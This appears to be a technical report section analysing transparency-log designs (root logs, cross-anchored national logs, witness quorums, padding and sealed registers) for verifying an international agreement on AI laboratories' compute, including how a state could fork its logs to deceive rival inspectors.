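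### Why one honest log is sometimes too few

According to Hof, the system detects a fork as long as the bound log or at least one witnessing log is honest. Maniatis and Baker describe an attack that appears to contradict this. A dishonest service splits its history, entangles one branch with a second service and the other with a third, and goes undetected even though both other services are honest.

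Suppose state X's agency forks its national log at 09:10 on 3 March. The version it shows Y records a maintenance shutdown at laboratory X1, and the version it shows Z records a training run there. Y's agency finds X's new checkpoint consistent with the last one it received and enters it in its log. Z's agency does the same with the other version. Each state's inspectors then look up X's checkpoint in their own agency's log and find what they expected. Both agencies have followed the protocol, but it does not require them to check that they received the same checkpoint.

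In Hof's design, the logs and their users agree in advance which witnessing logs count, so everyone checks the same ones. If the three states adopted such a rule, X would have to get both the shutdown version and the training version into the same log.

| Where inspectors look for X's checkpoint | What X does to deceive both states | Result if Y's and Z's logs are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Only in their own state's log | Enters one version in each log | Nobody notices until Y and Z compare |
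| In any one of the named logs | Enters one version in each log | Nobody notices until Y and Z compare |
| In every named log, and the logs do not compare checkpoints | Enters both versions in both logs | A monitor of either log finds the conflict |
| In every named log, and the logs compare before admitting | Tries to enter both versions in both logs | Each log refuses the second version |

Hof's claim holds under the rules in the last two rows, even if one of the witnessing logs is corrupt. Suppose Z's agency conspires with X, and inspectors from a fourth state, W, require X's checkpoint to be in both Y's and Z's logs. Z's log will accept anything, but Y's honest log protects W because it either rejects a second version of the checkpoint or records both versions where a monitor can see them. The draft doesn't state that an auditor must check every named log, but it seems to assume so, because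 it requires the auditor to allow for the slowest log's delay.

Requiring every log is an extreme case of the quorum condition for witnesses, under which any two sets of signers must share an honest one. If inspectors require all five of five logs, one honest log is enough. If they let X miss one, at least three of the five must be honest. But requiring every log would let any rival state make X's records unacceptable by refusing to enter them.

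Maniatis and Baker argue that their attack harms only the dishonest service's clients, because a client whose record appears in one branch cannot prove it to people who saw the other. This is reasonable for a time-stamping company, whose customers want others to find their records. In an arms agreement, however, the party that made the record may want to hide it, and the harm falls on state Y, which believes that X1 has shut down.

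### Forwarding what a rival has signed

To fix this, Maniatis and Baker propose that whenever a service sends a thread to another, it also passes on all the signed threads it has received from third parties since the last time. They compare this to a known solution to the Byzantine generals problem, in which commanders must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. If the commanders sign their orders and pass on the orders they receive, the signatures on two contradictory orders prove that the same traitor gave both.

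In the example, X signs two conflicting checkpoints at 09:10, one for Y and one for Z. At 09:20, Y sends Z its own new checkpoint and a copy of the one it received from X. Z compares that copy with the checkpoint it received from X. The root hashes differ and both checkpoints carry X's signature, so Z detects the deception ten minutes after it began.

Forwarding also deals with a party that withholds its checkpoints. If X sends its 09:10 checkpoint to Z and tells Y that the line is down, Z's copy reaches Y in the next round.

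The repair needs a channel between Y and Z that X does not control. *Fortress* (2026), a design for auditing online services, explains why this is hard for ordinary users. Two people who want to compare what a server has told them usually have to send their messages through that same server, which can alter them. Signing the messages would help only if each already had the other's genuine key, and they would get those keys from the server too. Governments do not have this problem, because their delegations can exchange keys in person when they sign the agreement, and their embassies can carry messages if the network fails. If X carried the messages between Y and Z, it could still block them, but Y and Z expect one every ten minutes and would notice the gap.

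With this repair, the states no longer depend on every inspector following the rule about named logs. The rule is still worth keeping, because forwarding detects a fork one round late, when an inspector may already have relied on the false checkpoint. A strict rule prevents that if the logs compare checkpoints before admitting them.

### A log entry and a witness's signature

Y could also help to police X's log by acting as a witness and signing X's checkpoints. In the example, Y's national log would receive six checkpoints a round, four from its own laboratories and two from its rivals. After a year it would hold 315,360 entries, so an inclusion proof would take 19 hashes.

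| | Y signs X's checkpoint as a witness | Y enters X's checkpoint in its log |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with X's earlier checkpoints | Always | Only if the rules require it |
| What Y has to keep | X's latest checkpoint | All of X's checkpoints |
| What X hands to an inspector | 64 bytes | About 720 bytes (19 hashes and Y's checkpoint) |
| When the proof is ready | Immediately | After Y's next checkpoint |

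A witness's signature on a checkpoint is smaller and quicker than a log entry, and it can stop a fork before anyone relies on it. But its date is only as reliable as the witness, and anyone who steals the witness's key can sign backdated checkpoints for years afterwards. The date of a log entry depends on the entries around it. Y could not insert an extra X checkpoint into last month's records without breaking the consistency of its own log, and Z could detect the change because it holds Y's checkpoints from that month.

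A log that has accepted two conflicting checkpoints from X also preserves the evidence, since it contains both with X's signature on each, whereas a witness that refuses to sign may keep no record of why. But an entry alone does not show that anyone compared the checkpoints.

States can have both advantages if their agencies compare checkpoints before entering them, as the services in timeline entanglement do. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain* (Zhou, 2024) describes a small working example for Sigstore's log of software signatures. A program on a public ledger linked to Ethereum takes each new checkpoint together with a proof that it is consistent with the previous one. The record shows when the checkpoint appeared and that entries had only been added to the log. Agencies should also log the checkpoints they refuse.

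### Providers that check each other's roots

*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) helps users of messaging services find out whether a provider has given them false encryption keys for their contacts. Each provider signs the root of its key directory about once an hour and sends it to the other providers, which check the signature and confirm that the root contains the hash of the previous one. A user's software then asks one or more randomly chosen providers which root they received, and compares the answer with the root its own provider gave it.

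This is cross-checking without cross-anchoring, because the providers store the roots they receive but do not build them into their own histories. A provider could therefore later change its account of what it had received. The scheme uses very little data, about 2.5 kilobytes a day for each provider observed.

Melara and colleagues calculate how likely users are to notice a fork if they ask only some of the providers. The best strategy for a dishonest provider is to show one root to half of the others and a different root to the rest. If two users on opposite sides of the fork each ask *k* providers at random, each user misses the fork with probability (1/2)<sup>k</sup>, and both miss it with probability (1/4)<sup>k</sup>. When each asks five, they detect it 99.9% of the time. If a share *p* of the providers conspires and tells each user what that user expects to hear, the chance that both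 miss it rises to:

```
((1 + p) / 2)^(2k)

k = 5,  p = 0.1:   0.55^10  =  0.003   (99.7% detection)
k = 5,  p = 0.5:   0.75^10  =  0.056   (94% detection)
```

The two users are certain to find the fork if they agree on one honest provider and both ask it. Hof's rule about named logs works for the same reason.

Random sampling makes sense when thousands of providers serve millions of phones, but inspectorates have little use for it because each can ask all the others. Even in an agreement among forty states, an inspectorate that asked all the others for X's latest checkpoint would receive about four kilobytes in total.

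Rivals may be slow to start checking each other's logs. In a post to a mailing list for Tor developers, Melara (2016) described mutual checking by providers as the ideal deployment of CONIKS, but she expected separate auditors to do the job in most cases, at least until CONIKS had standard protocols and data formats. States that planned to check each other's logs would also have to agree on a checkpoint format first.

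### Messages, bytes and computing load

With *n* parties, each sends its checkpoint to *n* − 1 others, so a round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, not counting receipts. Three states need 6 messages, and twelve laboratories, four in each state, need 132. Of these, 36 would pass between laboratories under the same government and would not protect against cheating by that government.

Six messages are enough to bind the three national logs, but, like a single root log, they do not expose an agency that enters both branches of X1's log in the same national log. The agencies can fix this by adding their laboratories' checkpoints and consistency proofs to the messages. The six messages would then carry 30 checkpoints, and Y's and Z's agencies would compare each laboratory's checkpoint with the previous one.

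Forwarding adds *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) checkpoint copies a round, if nobody sends a party's own checkpoint back to it. That makes 6 copies for three states and 1,320 for twelve laboratories. At 112 bytes each, the 1,320 copies come to about 21 megabytes a day for the whole group. The parties could avoid most of this traffic if each sent a single hash of the checkpoints it received that round, in a fixed order, and they exchanged the copies only when the hashes differed.

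Maniatis and Baker measured the computing load of their prototype, Timeweave, on a server with two 1-gigahertz Pentium III processors. Each machine advanced its history once a second and exchanged threads with all the others every ten minutes. For groups of up to 1,000 machines, Timeweave used 2 to 8% of the server's processing capacity. The load grew almost in proportion to the number of threads received, and Maniatis and Baker concluded that larger groups would have to exchange threads less often.

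A machine in a group of 1,000 receives 999 threads every ten minutes. A laboratory in a group of twelve would receive 11, about a ninetieth as many, so the load would have been trivial even on 2002 hardware. The measurements did not include forwarding, which Maniatis and Baker had planned but not yet added.

For large groups, they suggested that each service exchange threads only with a few neighbours and date more distant events through a chain of intermediaries. This would be a poor choice for rival states, because a dishonest state could sit between two honest ones and control what each learned about the other. When every state exchanges threads with every other, any two honest states are in direct contact, and one round of forwarding exposes a fork.

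## Single root, several roots or none: the architectures compared

A group of states could adopt a root log, cross-anchoring, both or neither. With only three states, two colluders leave a single honest party, so suppose that V and W join X, Y and Z. They have no large laboratories, but each has an inspectorate and an agency that can keep a log and sign checkpoints. The five states can choose among five designs:

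- Direct reading: every inspectorate follows all twelve laboratory logs itself, and nobody keeps a national log or a root log.
- Single root: the states build the three-level hierarchy, and one international body runs the root log alone.
- Witnessed root: the hierarchy is the same, but inspectors accept a root checkpoint only if at least four of the five states have signed it as witnesses.
- Mesh: the five agencies cross-anchor their national logs, and there is no root log.
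- Root with mesh: one international body runs a root log, and the agencies also cross-anchor their national logs.

For fairness, the comparison includes the safeguards already worked out for hierarchies and cross-anchoring. Anyone who admits a checkpoint compares it with the last one from the same log. The agencies send their laboratories' checkpoints and consistency proofs along with their own. In the mesh, each agency also forwards the signed checkpoints it has received from the others. In the hierarchies, every inspectorate checks each laboratory's midnight slot against the checkpoints it relied on that day.

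### Five designs under four attacks

Laboratory X1 again shows Y branch A of its log, with the maintenance shutdown, and Z branch B, with the training run. X tries this in four situations:

- X acts alone. X1 and X's agency fork their logs, and everyone else is honest.
- X also controls the operator of the root log.
- X and Y collude against Z. The operator is honest, V and W receive branch A, and Y will say whatever X wants.
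- X controls the operator, and Y's inspectors and Z's inspectors have no trusted witness in common. X needs the operator here because an honest one would refuse the fork whichever witnesses the inspectors trusted.

The table gives the result if the inspectorates do only what the design requires of them.

| Design | X acts alone | X controls the operator | X and Y collude against Z | X controls the operator, and Y and Z share no witness |
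|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | Nobody notices | Nobody notices | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |
| Single root | Operator refuses branch B | Nobody notices | Operator refuses branch B | Nobody notices |
| Witnessed root | Operator refuses branch B | Midnight check finds it within a day | Operator refuses branch B | Nobody notices |
| Mesh | Other states find it one round later | Other states find it one round later | Other states find it one round later | Other states find it one round later |
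| Root with mesh | Operator refuses branch B | Other states find it one round later | Operator refuses branch B | Other states find it one round later |

Direct reading fails in every column because nothing in it makes two states look at the same checkpoint. If Y and Z exchanged the checkpoints they held for X1, they would find the fork at once, and the same exchange would fix the other designs. When X and Y collude, however, Z has to exchange checkpoints with V or W, because Y would show Z a copy of branch B and Z would wrongly conclude that there was no fork.

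Colluding does not help X and Y against an honest operator, because the operator compares X1's checkpoints with each other and does not rely on any state's account of them. But this result depends on V and W being in the agreement. If the agreement had only three states, Z would be the only honest reader, so X would not need a fork. It could keep a single false history, and Y could support it. For example, if Y's chip manufacturer confirmed a false delivery figure, the two sets of records would match, and no arrangement of logs could reveal that the figure was false.

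The witnessed root gives only partial protection when X controls the operator. The witnesses stop X and the operator from forking the root log, since each version would need four signatures. But X's agency can still enter both of X1's branches in one national log if the operator skips its check on the laboratories. Y's and Z's proofs then lead to the same root checkpoint, with genuine signatures from honest witnesses who never saw a laboratory's checkpoint. The midnight check catches this because all the inspectorates look at one slot in one log, and its contents cannot be consistent with both branches. The same check fails under an unwitnessed root, since the operator can show Y and Z different root logs, each with its own midnight slot. The witnesses could catch X1's fork before midnight if they also received the laboratories' checkpoints and proofs.

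The mesh gives the same result in every column because it has no operator to capture and does not depend on trusted witnesses. This is least obvious in the last column, where Z's inspectors can use the checkpoint that Y's agency forwards even if they think the agency thoroughly dishonest. The checkpoint carries X's signature, which Y cannot forge.

Because forwarding exposes a fork one round late, inspectors in a mesh should wait one round before they rely on a new record.

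### How many signatures a root checkpoint needs

The witnessed root depends on the number of signatures, Q, that the inspectors require. If F of the N witnesses might sign two conflicting checkpoints, then by the rule given earlier 2Q − N must exceed F, because any two sets of Q signers share at least 2Q − N witnesses.

```
No fork:   2Q - N > F

N = 5, Q = 4:   2 x 4 - 5 = 3    so F can be at most 2
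```

When a checkpoint needs signatures from four of five witnesses, two conflicting checkpoints must share at least three signers. For example, V, W, X and Y might sign one, and V, W, X and Z the other. Getting both accepted therefore takes at least three dishonest witnesses.

Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the same rule as a lemma, in different notation. They write the number of witnesses as VF + 1, where V is a ratio they choose, and set the number of signatures at (V + 1)F/2 + 1. Substituting N for VF + 1 gives (N + F + 1)/2, which is 4 for five witnesses, two of them dishonest.

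Dishonest witnesses can also refuse to sign. If R of them refuse, the log can continue only if the remaining N − R are enough, so Q must be no larger than N − R. With N = 5 and Q = 4, one refusal does no harm and two stop the log. The two conditions combine into one:

```
No fork and no halt:   N > F + 2R

F = 2, R = 1:   5 > 4    five witnesses are enough
F = 2, R = 2:   5 > 6    false: seven witnesses are needed
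```

Four signatures out of five therefore withstand two dishonest witnesses who sign everything, but only one who signs nothing.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also work out how often the honest witnesses must be online if the dishonest ones ignore every request. On average, Q honest witnesses must be available, so the honest ones must be online for at least a share (Q + F)/N of the time. With four required signatures, five witnesses and one dishonest witness, that share is 5/5, so the honest witnesses can never go offline. With two dishonest witnesses it is 6/5, which is impossible. Meiklejohn and colleagues call perfect uptime unrealistic, and their simulations assume at most 99%.

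Niels Möller reached the same rule on the Sigsum log project's mailing list by working out the attacker's best plan, which is to have every dishonest witness sign both versions and to split the honest witnesses between the two. Suppose a reader requires signatures from five of eight witnesses, and six of the eight are honest. Each version gets three honest signatures and two dishonest ones, so both reach five and the fork succeeds. This reader is safe only if at least seven of the witnesses are honest.

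A bare majority is thus a weak rule, but sometimes a reasonable one. In a discussion on the same list about a network of 15 witness devices, Dahlberg (2025) suggested requiring eight signatures. Möller pointed out that an attacker who controlled the log and one device could fork the log by getting seven honest devices to sign each version and using the compromised device to sign both. He still accepted the policy, at least as a starting point. The easiest attack on the devices might well be through their software updates, which could compromise all 15 as easily as one. Requiring more signatures does not help when the signers can fail together, and governments can choose to collude.

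### Three witnesses in one alliance

Suppose V, W and X form a military alliance, and V and W will sign whatever X asks them to. F is now 3. If four signatures are required, the allies can sign both checkpoints while Y signs one and Z signs the other, giving each checkpoint four signatures. To prevent this, 2Q − 5 must exceed 3, so Q must be 5.

Requiring all five signatures protects Y and Z, but any state can then stop the root log by withholding its signature, and an ordinary breakdown can stop it too. If each witness were online 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be online in only 95% of rounds, and inspectors would have to reject about seven of each day's 144 root checkpoints. If only four signatures were required, they would reject about one a week.

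No other signature rule would remove the dilemma. *Asymmetric Distributed Trust* (Cachin and Tackmann, 2019) gives a general test based on the largest groups whose members might all fail together. If any three of these groups together include every participant, no rule can both prevent forks and keep the system running. Here the groups are the alliance, Y alone and Z alone, which together include all five states.

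A rule that names states can still reduce the number of vetoes. Inspectors could require signatures from Y, from Z and from any two of the three allies. The alliance cannot fork the log, because every valid checkpoint needs Y and Z. Y and Z together cannot fork it either, because any two pairs of allies share a member, who would have to sign both versions. One ally alone can no longer halt the log, though Y and Z each still can. The policy files that Glasklar Teknik describes for Sigsum already let a verifier put witnesses in named groups and attach a rule to a group.

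Rules of this kind also stop a state from gaining influence by running more machines. *Simplified SCP* (Mazières, Losa and Gafni, 2019), which describes the consensus protocol of the payment network Stellar, gives an example in which Europe and China each contribute three machines to every quorum, although Europe runs four and China 1,000. China's extra machines give it no extra votes. But two quorums could contain entirely different Chinese machines, so the guaranteed overlap comes from Europe, where any two choices of three out of four share at least two. To guarantee overlap within every group, each group's threshold should be more than half of its members, as two out of three is for the allies.

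The simplest remedy is a sixth witness from outside the alliance. With N = 6 and Q = 5, the log withstands three allies who sign everything and one state that refuses to sign. To also withstand all three allies refusing together, it would need ten witnesses and seven signatures. The parties to a small agreement may not find ten governments to act as witnesses, let alone ten that neither bloc suspects.

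States will also disagree about which of them form a bloc. Y may fear V, W and X, while X fears Y and Z. Cachin and Tackmann's model allows for this by letting each party name the groups that it thinks might fail together. For every pair of parties, any two quorums on which they rely must share a member that both consider honest. In the example, Y could demand all five signatures while the others accepted four. If X and a captured operator then forked the root log, Z would accept a checkpoint with four signatures, including its own. Z would refuse to sign the conflicting one, so Y would notice the missing signature and not be deceived. When a witness refuses to sign for political reasons, only Y's inspectors have to stop and wait, so a strict rule mostly burdens the state that chooses it.

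### Witnesses that two states do not share

Suppose Y's inspectors require signatures from V and Y, while Z's inspectors require signatures from W and Z. All four witnesses are honest, but X controls the operator. The operator keeps two root logs and sends one to V and Y and the other to W and Z. Each witness finds the log it receives consistent and signs. Both inspectorates accept what they see, and only X, X1 and the operator have broken any rules.

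The rule for a single list of witnesses extends to this case. If Y requires Q<sub>Y</sub> signatures, Z requires Q<sub>Z</sub>, and the two lists together contain N different witnesses, then at least Q<sub>Y</sub> + Q<sub>Z</sub> − N witnesses must sign for both.

```
No fork between Y and Z:   Qy + Qz - N > F

Y: V and Y.   Z: W and Z.     2 + 2 - 4 = 0    fails even if F = 0
Y: V, Y, S.   Z: W, Z, S.     3 + 3 - 5 = 1    works only if S is honest
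```

Neither state can require more signatures than its own list contains, so with separate lists the result is never above zero. This holds even with more witnesses, better equipment and complete honesty on both sides. A single shared witness S restores the common view but becomes a single point of trust. Mazières and colleagues state the same limit for consensus protocols, which can guarantee that two honest parties agree only if every quorum of one shares an honest member with every quorum of the other. Stellar illustrates this with two groups ordering dinner, where one can choose pizza and the other hamburgers.

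The same gap can separate an inspector from the monitors meant to protect it. In a 2022 message to the Sigsum list, Niels Möller argued that a witness's signature assures a verifier that monitors will also see the record, but only if the verifier and the monitors share witnesses. An inspectorate that carefully chose its witnesses from among its closest allies could cut itself off from everyone else's monitoring.

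Ripple, a payment network, shows how large the overlap may need to be when each participant keeps its own list. Cachin and Tackmann recount that early papers on Ripple asked for a 20% overlap between any two lists. A later analysis put the figure above 40%, and another found that it should be at least 90% and that the network could get stuck even at 99%. These percentages do not carry over to witnesses, because Ripple's participants have to agree on new transactions, which is harder than signing a log that already exists. But each later analysis found that participants had less freedom to choose their lists than the designers had thought.

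An agreement could deal with this by fixing a common list of witnesses and a minimum quorum. Each state could then demand extra signatures but not fewer. Meiklejohn and colleagues allow for such additions, such as a browser requiring a witness run by its own company. They leave open what happens when the list changes, but the formula gives a partial answer. If the five states replaced one witness, inspectors using the old list and inspectors using the new one would together rely on six witnesses. Since 4 + 4 − 6 = 2, the log would withstand one dishonest witness during the changeover instead of two. If the states replaced two witnesses at once, the log would not withstand even one, since 4 + 4 − 7 = 1.

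Monitors can also detect a fork when readers rely on separate lists of witnesses. The IETF draft on Merkle Tree Certificates advises monitors to check the checkpoints held by every witness that any reader trusts. This takes little work if the log is honest, because all its witnesses get the same tree. The monitor reads the entries once and otherwise needs only consistency proofs. In the example, a monitor in any state could collect the latest root checkpoint from V, W, Y and Z each round and would find the fork in the first round. Möller also suggested making the deception harder by having the log commit to a checkpoint before it learns which witness is asking. An operator that could not tell V from W would not know which version to send.

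### One place to compare, or no office to capture

The best argument for a single root is that everyone knows where to look. Two inspectorates can check whether they have the same list of national checkpoints by comparing one 32-byte hash. In a mesh of five states, the agencies exchange 20 messages a round and forward 60 copies of other states' checkpoints. That load is trivial, but with forty states it rises to 1,560 messages and 59,280 copies. Hashes can replace most of the copies, but each state would still have to maintain working links with 39 others.

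The organisations that allocate internet addresses have argued over the same choice since 2010. Five regional registries issue certificates that show who holds which addresses, and network operators use these to reject false claims. The IAB (2010), the board that advises on the internet's architecture, strongly recommended a single root. It acknowledged that several equal roots might appeal on grounds of fairness, but warned that they could make conflicting claims about the same address, leaving each operator to decide which to believe. The IAB also thought that a single root would have limited power, since operators who found it untrustworthy could ignore it. This safeguard would suit an arms agreement less well, because states that ignored the root would lose the common record they had set it up to provide.

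The registries built five roots instead. According to Huston, in *Models of Trust for the RPKI*, a single root was impractical because the central body's records did not show which registry held an address after a transfer between registries. The root would have had to certify information missing from those records. By 2018 the registries had concluded from experience that several overlapping roots would be less brittle than one, and the IAB (2018) accepted the change. An AI hierarchy would have a similar difficulty if a laboratory sold a data centre to a company in another state. The root log would need to record which national log was responsible from then on, and both states would have to confirm it.

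The five roots also created a new danger, because each registry can issue certificates for any address in the world. Huston points out that anyone who coerced a single registry could therefore mislead every network operator. The danger became more concrete in September 2023, when the Supreme Court of Mauritius placed the African registry under receivership. Two weeks later, Snijders (2023) told other network engineers in *constraining RPKI Trust Anchors* that the event had prompted him to rethink the system's trust model. An international log operator would also be subject to the courts and police of the country where it has its offices.

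The internet registries' experience is a reason to avoid several roots only where any one root can sign for everyone, because each extra root then gives an attacker another office to capture. In a mesh of logs, a captured agency in state V can sign only for V. It can lie about its own laboratories and withhold what it has received, but it cannot forge a checkpoint for state X. A mesh therefore gets safer as honest states join, whereas five registries that can each sign for everyone are only as safe as the weakest of them.

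The registries are now trying to get some of the benefits of a single root without creating one. *RPKI Trust Anchor Constraints* (Harrison, Bruijnzeels and colleagues, 2025), a draft whose five main contributors come from the five registries, proposes that each registry sign a statement of which addresses belong to which registry. Software that checks certificates would look for five matching statements and accept four if it could not find five. It would then reject a certificate from a registry that had no authority over the address. Four would be enough so that no single registry could make the check fail, as APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry, explains in *A solution to the concerns about the current RPKI Trust Anchor configuration* (2025). Any two groups of four registries share at least three members, so three registries would have to sign conflicting statements before two readers could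 accept different versions.

The draft also lets the remaining registries form a new group without a member they no longer trust, and a mesh of states would need the same ability. But if the registries split into groups of equal size, the software must proceed as though no group existed. A mesh that split evenly in two would have the same problem, and nobody above the states could declare which side held the valid record.

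Mutual exchange also lets a small agreement tolerate dishonest members with fewer participants. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesign of the browsers' certificate system in which monitors share what they have seen. It needs 2*f* + 1 monitors to withstand *f* dishonest ones. Witnesses who don't communicate with each other need 3*f* + 1 if the dishonest ones might either fork the log or refuse to sign. Three states that exchange checkpoints can therefore tolerate one dishonest state, while the witnessed root needs four. The smaller number is enough only if messages between honest monitors arrive within a known time and each honest monitor always has a link to another honest one. A prototype with 32 monitors, eight of them faulty, handled more certificates than the whole web now issues, but the test did not cover participants deliberately cutting each other's links,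 as states might in a crisis.

For five rival states, the root with a mesh is the better choice. It is the only hierarchy in which every attack in the table is noticed, and the mesh adds just 20 messages a round. The states could replace the root log, since their own logs would hold all the checkpoints it lists. Huston built a similar prototype for the internet registries, though only as a feasibility study. It placed a single root certificate above the five existing ones, whose records stayed unchanged. The main risk is that inspectorates come to rely on the root because it is easier and let the exchanges with their rivals lapse. The agreement should therefore treat a missed exchange as a breach even when the root log is working.

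Passport control already works in a similar way. *ePassport Basics*, from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, describes a system in which each state sets up a single national authority. Border officers need that authority's certificate to check the digital signatures in the state's passports. No world authority signs for the states. ICAO publishes a master list of the national certificates it has received through diplomatic channels, and border agencies can download them all at once. ICAO intends the list to complement the exchange of certificates between individual states, so a state that doubted the list could check it against a copy obtained directly from the other government.

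## What a national aggregator hides and what that costs in verification

The root with a mesh detects forks quickly because each agency sends its laboratories' checkpoints to rival agencies every ten minutes. A government may refuse to share these checkpoints because, although they contain no records, they show how fast each laboratory's log is growing.

### What a checkpoint gives away

In the format Mih proposes, a checkpoint reveals the log's size and cadence "and nothing else", but an observer can still learn a lot about a laboratory from these. In the four-entry log described earlier, state Y would see the size rise from one to two when X1 started its training run, to three when the run ended, and to four after the safety test. Y could not read the entries, but after a few such sequences it could guess what they were and how long X1 takes to test a finished model.

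A log of data-centre traffic reveals more. With one hash for every 150 packets, a data centre that sends out 200 million tokens a second adds 800 million entries every ten minutes. If X1 moved a quarter of its chips from answering users to training, it would add only about 600 million. Y would then know roughly how many chips X1 had moved, and when. Checkpoints from all of X's laboratories also show how many of them are active and when a new one opens.

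Daley warns that aggregate reports also leak information. A series of them may reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and patterns of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival can combine these with satellite images, power consumption, hiring and publications, and can store the data until better AI extracts more from it. Daley expects the fear of such leaks to grow in a cycle. The inspected state shares less, which raises doubts about its compliance. The other side then asks for more access, which makes the inspected state worry more about spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore shrink the range of agreements that both sides would accept.

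Daley argues from the history of arms control and does not measure any leak, but the traffic example suggests that the worry is justified for raw log sizes. He wants monitoring channels to have what he calls filterability, meaning that the channel itself separates evidence of compliance from everything else, so nobody has to trust inspectors to ignore what they see. He considers filterability unproven against a hostile state.

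### One national hash in place of four checkpoints

If state X's agency keeps its laboratories' checkpoints private, outsiders see only the national checkpoint in the root log. The root hash in that checkpoint depends on all four laboratories' checkpoints, but outsiders cannot recover them from it, because each laboratory checkpoint contains a root hash and a signature that they cannot guess. The national log grows by four entries a round however busy the laboratories are, so state Y learns nothing about their pace.

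Y also cannot find two branches of X1's log inside one national log, because it no longer has the entries it would need. The international body cannot compare X1's checkpoints, and the other agencies have none to forward.

Ordinary inspections also reveal the laboratories' activity, so a plain aggregator hides it only from states that don't inspect. When X1 proves a single record to Y's inspectors, the proof includes the checkpoint that covers the record, which reveals the size of X1's log. The midnight check gives every inspectorate the size of each laboratory's log once a day.

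### Fixed times and padded sizes

Mih allows a log's operator to add reserved entries if the number of entries is sensitive, but does not define a padding scheme. A fixed batch size would work. In the running example, X1 logs about 19,000 records every ten minutes. It could commit to adding exactly 50,000 entries each round and make up the difference with entries that consist of the word "padding" and a long random string. Once hashed, these would look like any other entry, provided that X1 also salts its real records with random strings. If a round produced more than 50,000 records, X1 would hold the surplus for the next round, and those records would get a later date.

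The checkpoints would also have to appear at fixed times. Mih's cadence sets only the longest interval allowed, so a laboratory could publish early whenever it had something new, and the timing would reveal that it did.

Y then learns only the quota, and the agreement could set the same quota for every laboratory. Neither side has to trust anyone new. X1's log would grow to 2.6 billion entries a year, so an inclusion proof would need 32 hashes instead of 30.

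Audits need more challenges because only 38% of the entries are real and the rest are padding. To keep a 96% chance of detecting misreporting in one record out of a thousand, an auditor would need about 8,400 challenges instead of 3,200. An auditor who saw which challenges landed on padding could also estimate the share of real entries to within about one percentage point, so the secure facility that examines the records should report only whether each challenge passed.

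The national log needs padding too. Suppose that state X's agency originally added an entry only when a laboratory had new records, and compare the sizes that Y would read in X's root-level entries on the morning of 3 March:

| X's entry in the root log | Entries only for new records | Four slots every round | Sixteen slots every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:20 | 20,118 | 35,356 | 141,424 |
| 09:30 | 20,121 | 35,360 | 141,440 |
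| 09:40 | 20,122 | 35,364 | 141,456 |
| What Y can infer | Three laboratories had new records in one round, and one in the next | X has four laboratories; Y will notice if a fifth opens | X has at most sixteen laboratories |

Over several months, the sizes in the first column would show Y the working patterns of X's laboratories, including their nights, holidays and busy weeks before a release. With four fixed slots, Y sees only the number of laboratories. With sixteen, the agency hides that number too by filling the twelve spare slots with hashes of random strings, which outsiders cannot tell from salted checkpoints. The national log then gains 840,960 entries a year, and its part of a proof takes 20 hashes instead of 18. Y can still see when the agency misses a whole round.

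### Decoy logs and a sealed register

Once the laboratories pad their logs, the agency has much less to hide. X1's checkpoint would contain a scheduled time, an entry count that is a multiple of 50,000, and a root hash that means nothing to outsiders. The agency could publish the checkpoint with its consistency proof, and any state could then search for rival branches.

The agency could still keep the number and identity of the laboratories secret if it numbered the logs from 1 to 16 instead of naming them, and ran twelve of them itself as decoys containing only padding. But X1 could then keep one history in log 3 and another in log 7, and show them to different states, while each log remained consistent.

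To prevent this, inspectors need a fixed link between logs and buildings that does not reveal all the buildings at once. Philippe, Glaser and Felten, in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, designed a similar scheme for a declaration of North Korea's nuclear sites. They lay a grid of 151,200 points over the country and give each point a leaf in a Merkle tree. Each leaf commits to either the details of a site or the absence of one, and random numbers make the two look alike. Only 100 to 200 leaves would describe real sites. North Korea would publish the root hash at the start and open the leaves one at a time as negotiations advanced.

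State X could commit to a register of this kind in the root log, with each leaf naming the logs that cover the data centres at that point. When inspectors visited X1's building, X would open the leaf for that location. Y and Z would get the same answer, because each point has only one leaf. If Y suspected an undeclared data centre, it would give X the coordinates, and X would have to show that the register included the site or accept a special inspection, as in the North Korean plan. Y would not have to trust X's agency, but it would need satellites and informants to find buildings that X had left out.

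The register and the salted slots have to stay secret for decades, so both sides need confidence in the hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each party propose a function it trusts and that the parties combine the two, so that the result is secure if either function is. In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) built such a combination from American and Russian hash functions for a system that tracks individual warheads.

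### Opening slots at random

Some laboratories may refuse to pad their logs, and a state may not want to publish even padded checkpoints. X could instead keep the national entries secret and open a few when challenged. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes a similar procedure for missile silos. A state makes a cryptographically protected declaration, a public random number generator helps select the silos, and the state shows by satellite that they are empty.

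Finding a fork requires choosing at random which slots to open. Philippe and colleagues note that North Korea might prefer to choose the order in which it reveals its sites, but if X chose the slots, it would show Y only branch A and Z only branch B. The random choice must also come after the root log has committed to the slots. Y and Z could each contribute a random string, so that neither has to trust the other's.

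Suppose the agency alternates between X1's two branches, and Z already holds a checkpoint from branch B. Each slot that Z opens has an even chance of belonging to branch A, in which case X1 cannot supply a consistency proof. Ten openings expose the fork with a probability of 99.9%. If the agency entered branch B only once, Z would almost certainly find the fork with a single opening. The agency could instead make most of the entries from branch B, but that would make the fork easier for Y to find:

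```
q = share of X1's slots that hold branch B

Z misses the fork in 10 openings:   q^10
Y misses the fork in 10 openings:   (1 - q)^10
Both miss it:                       at most (1/4)^10, about one in a million
```

Each opening reveals the size of X1's log at one moment. Ten openings a month would give Y a rough curve of X1's activity, unless X1 padded its log, in which case they would reveal only the quota.

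### Monitors who read the entries on site

X could also let a foreign monitor read all 576 daily checkpoints inside the agency's building and take out only a verdict for each laboratory. X would have to trust the monitor not to remember or smuggle out the sizes. Y would have to trust its monitor and the computer that checked the proofs. Y would want to bring that computer, and X would want to keep it afterwards. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that the inspected side insist on teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another.

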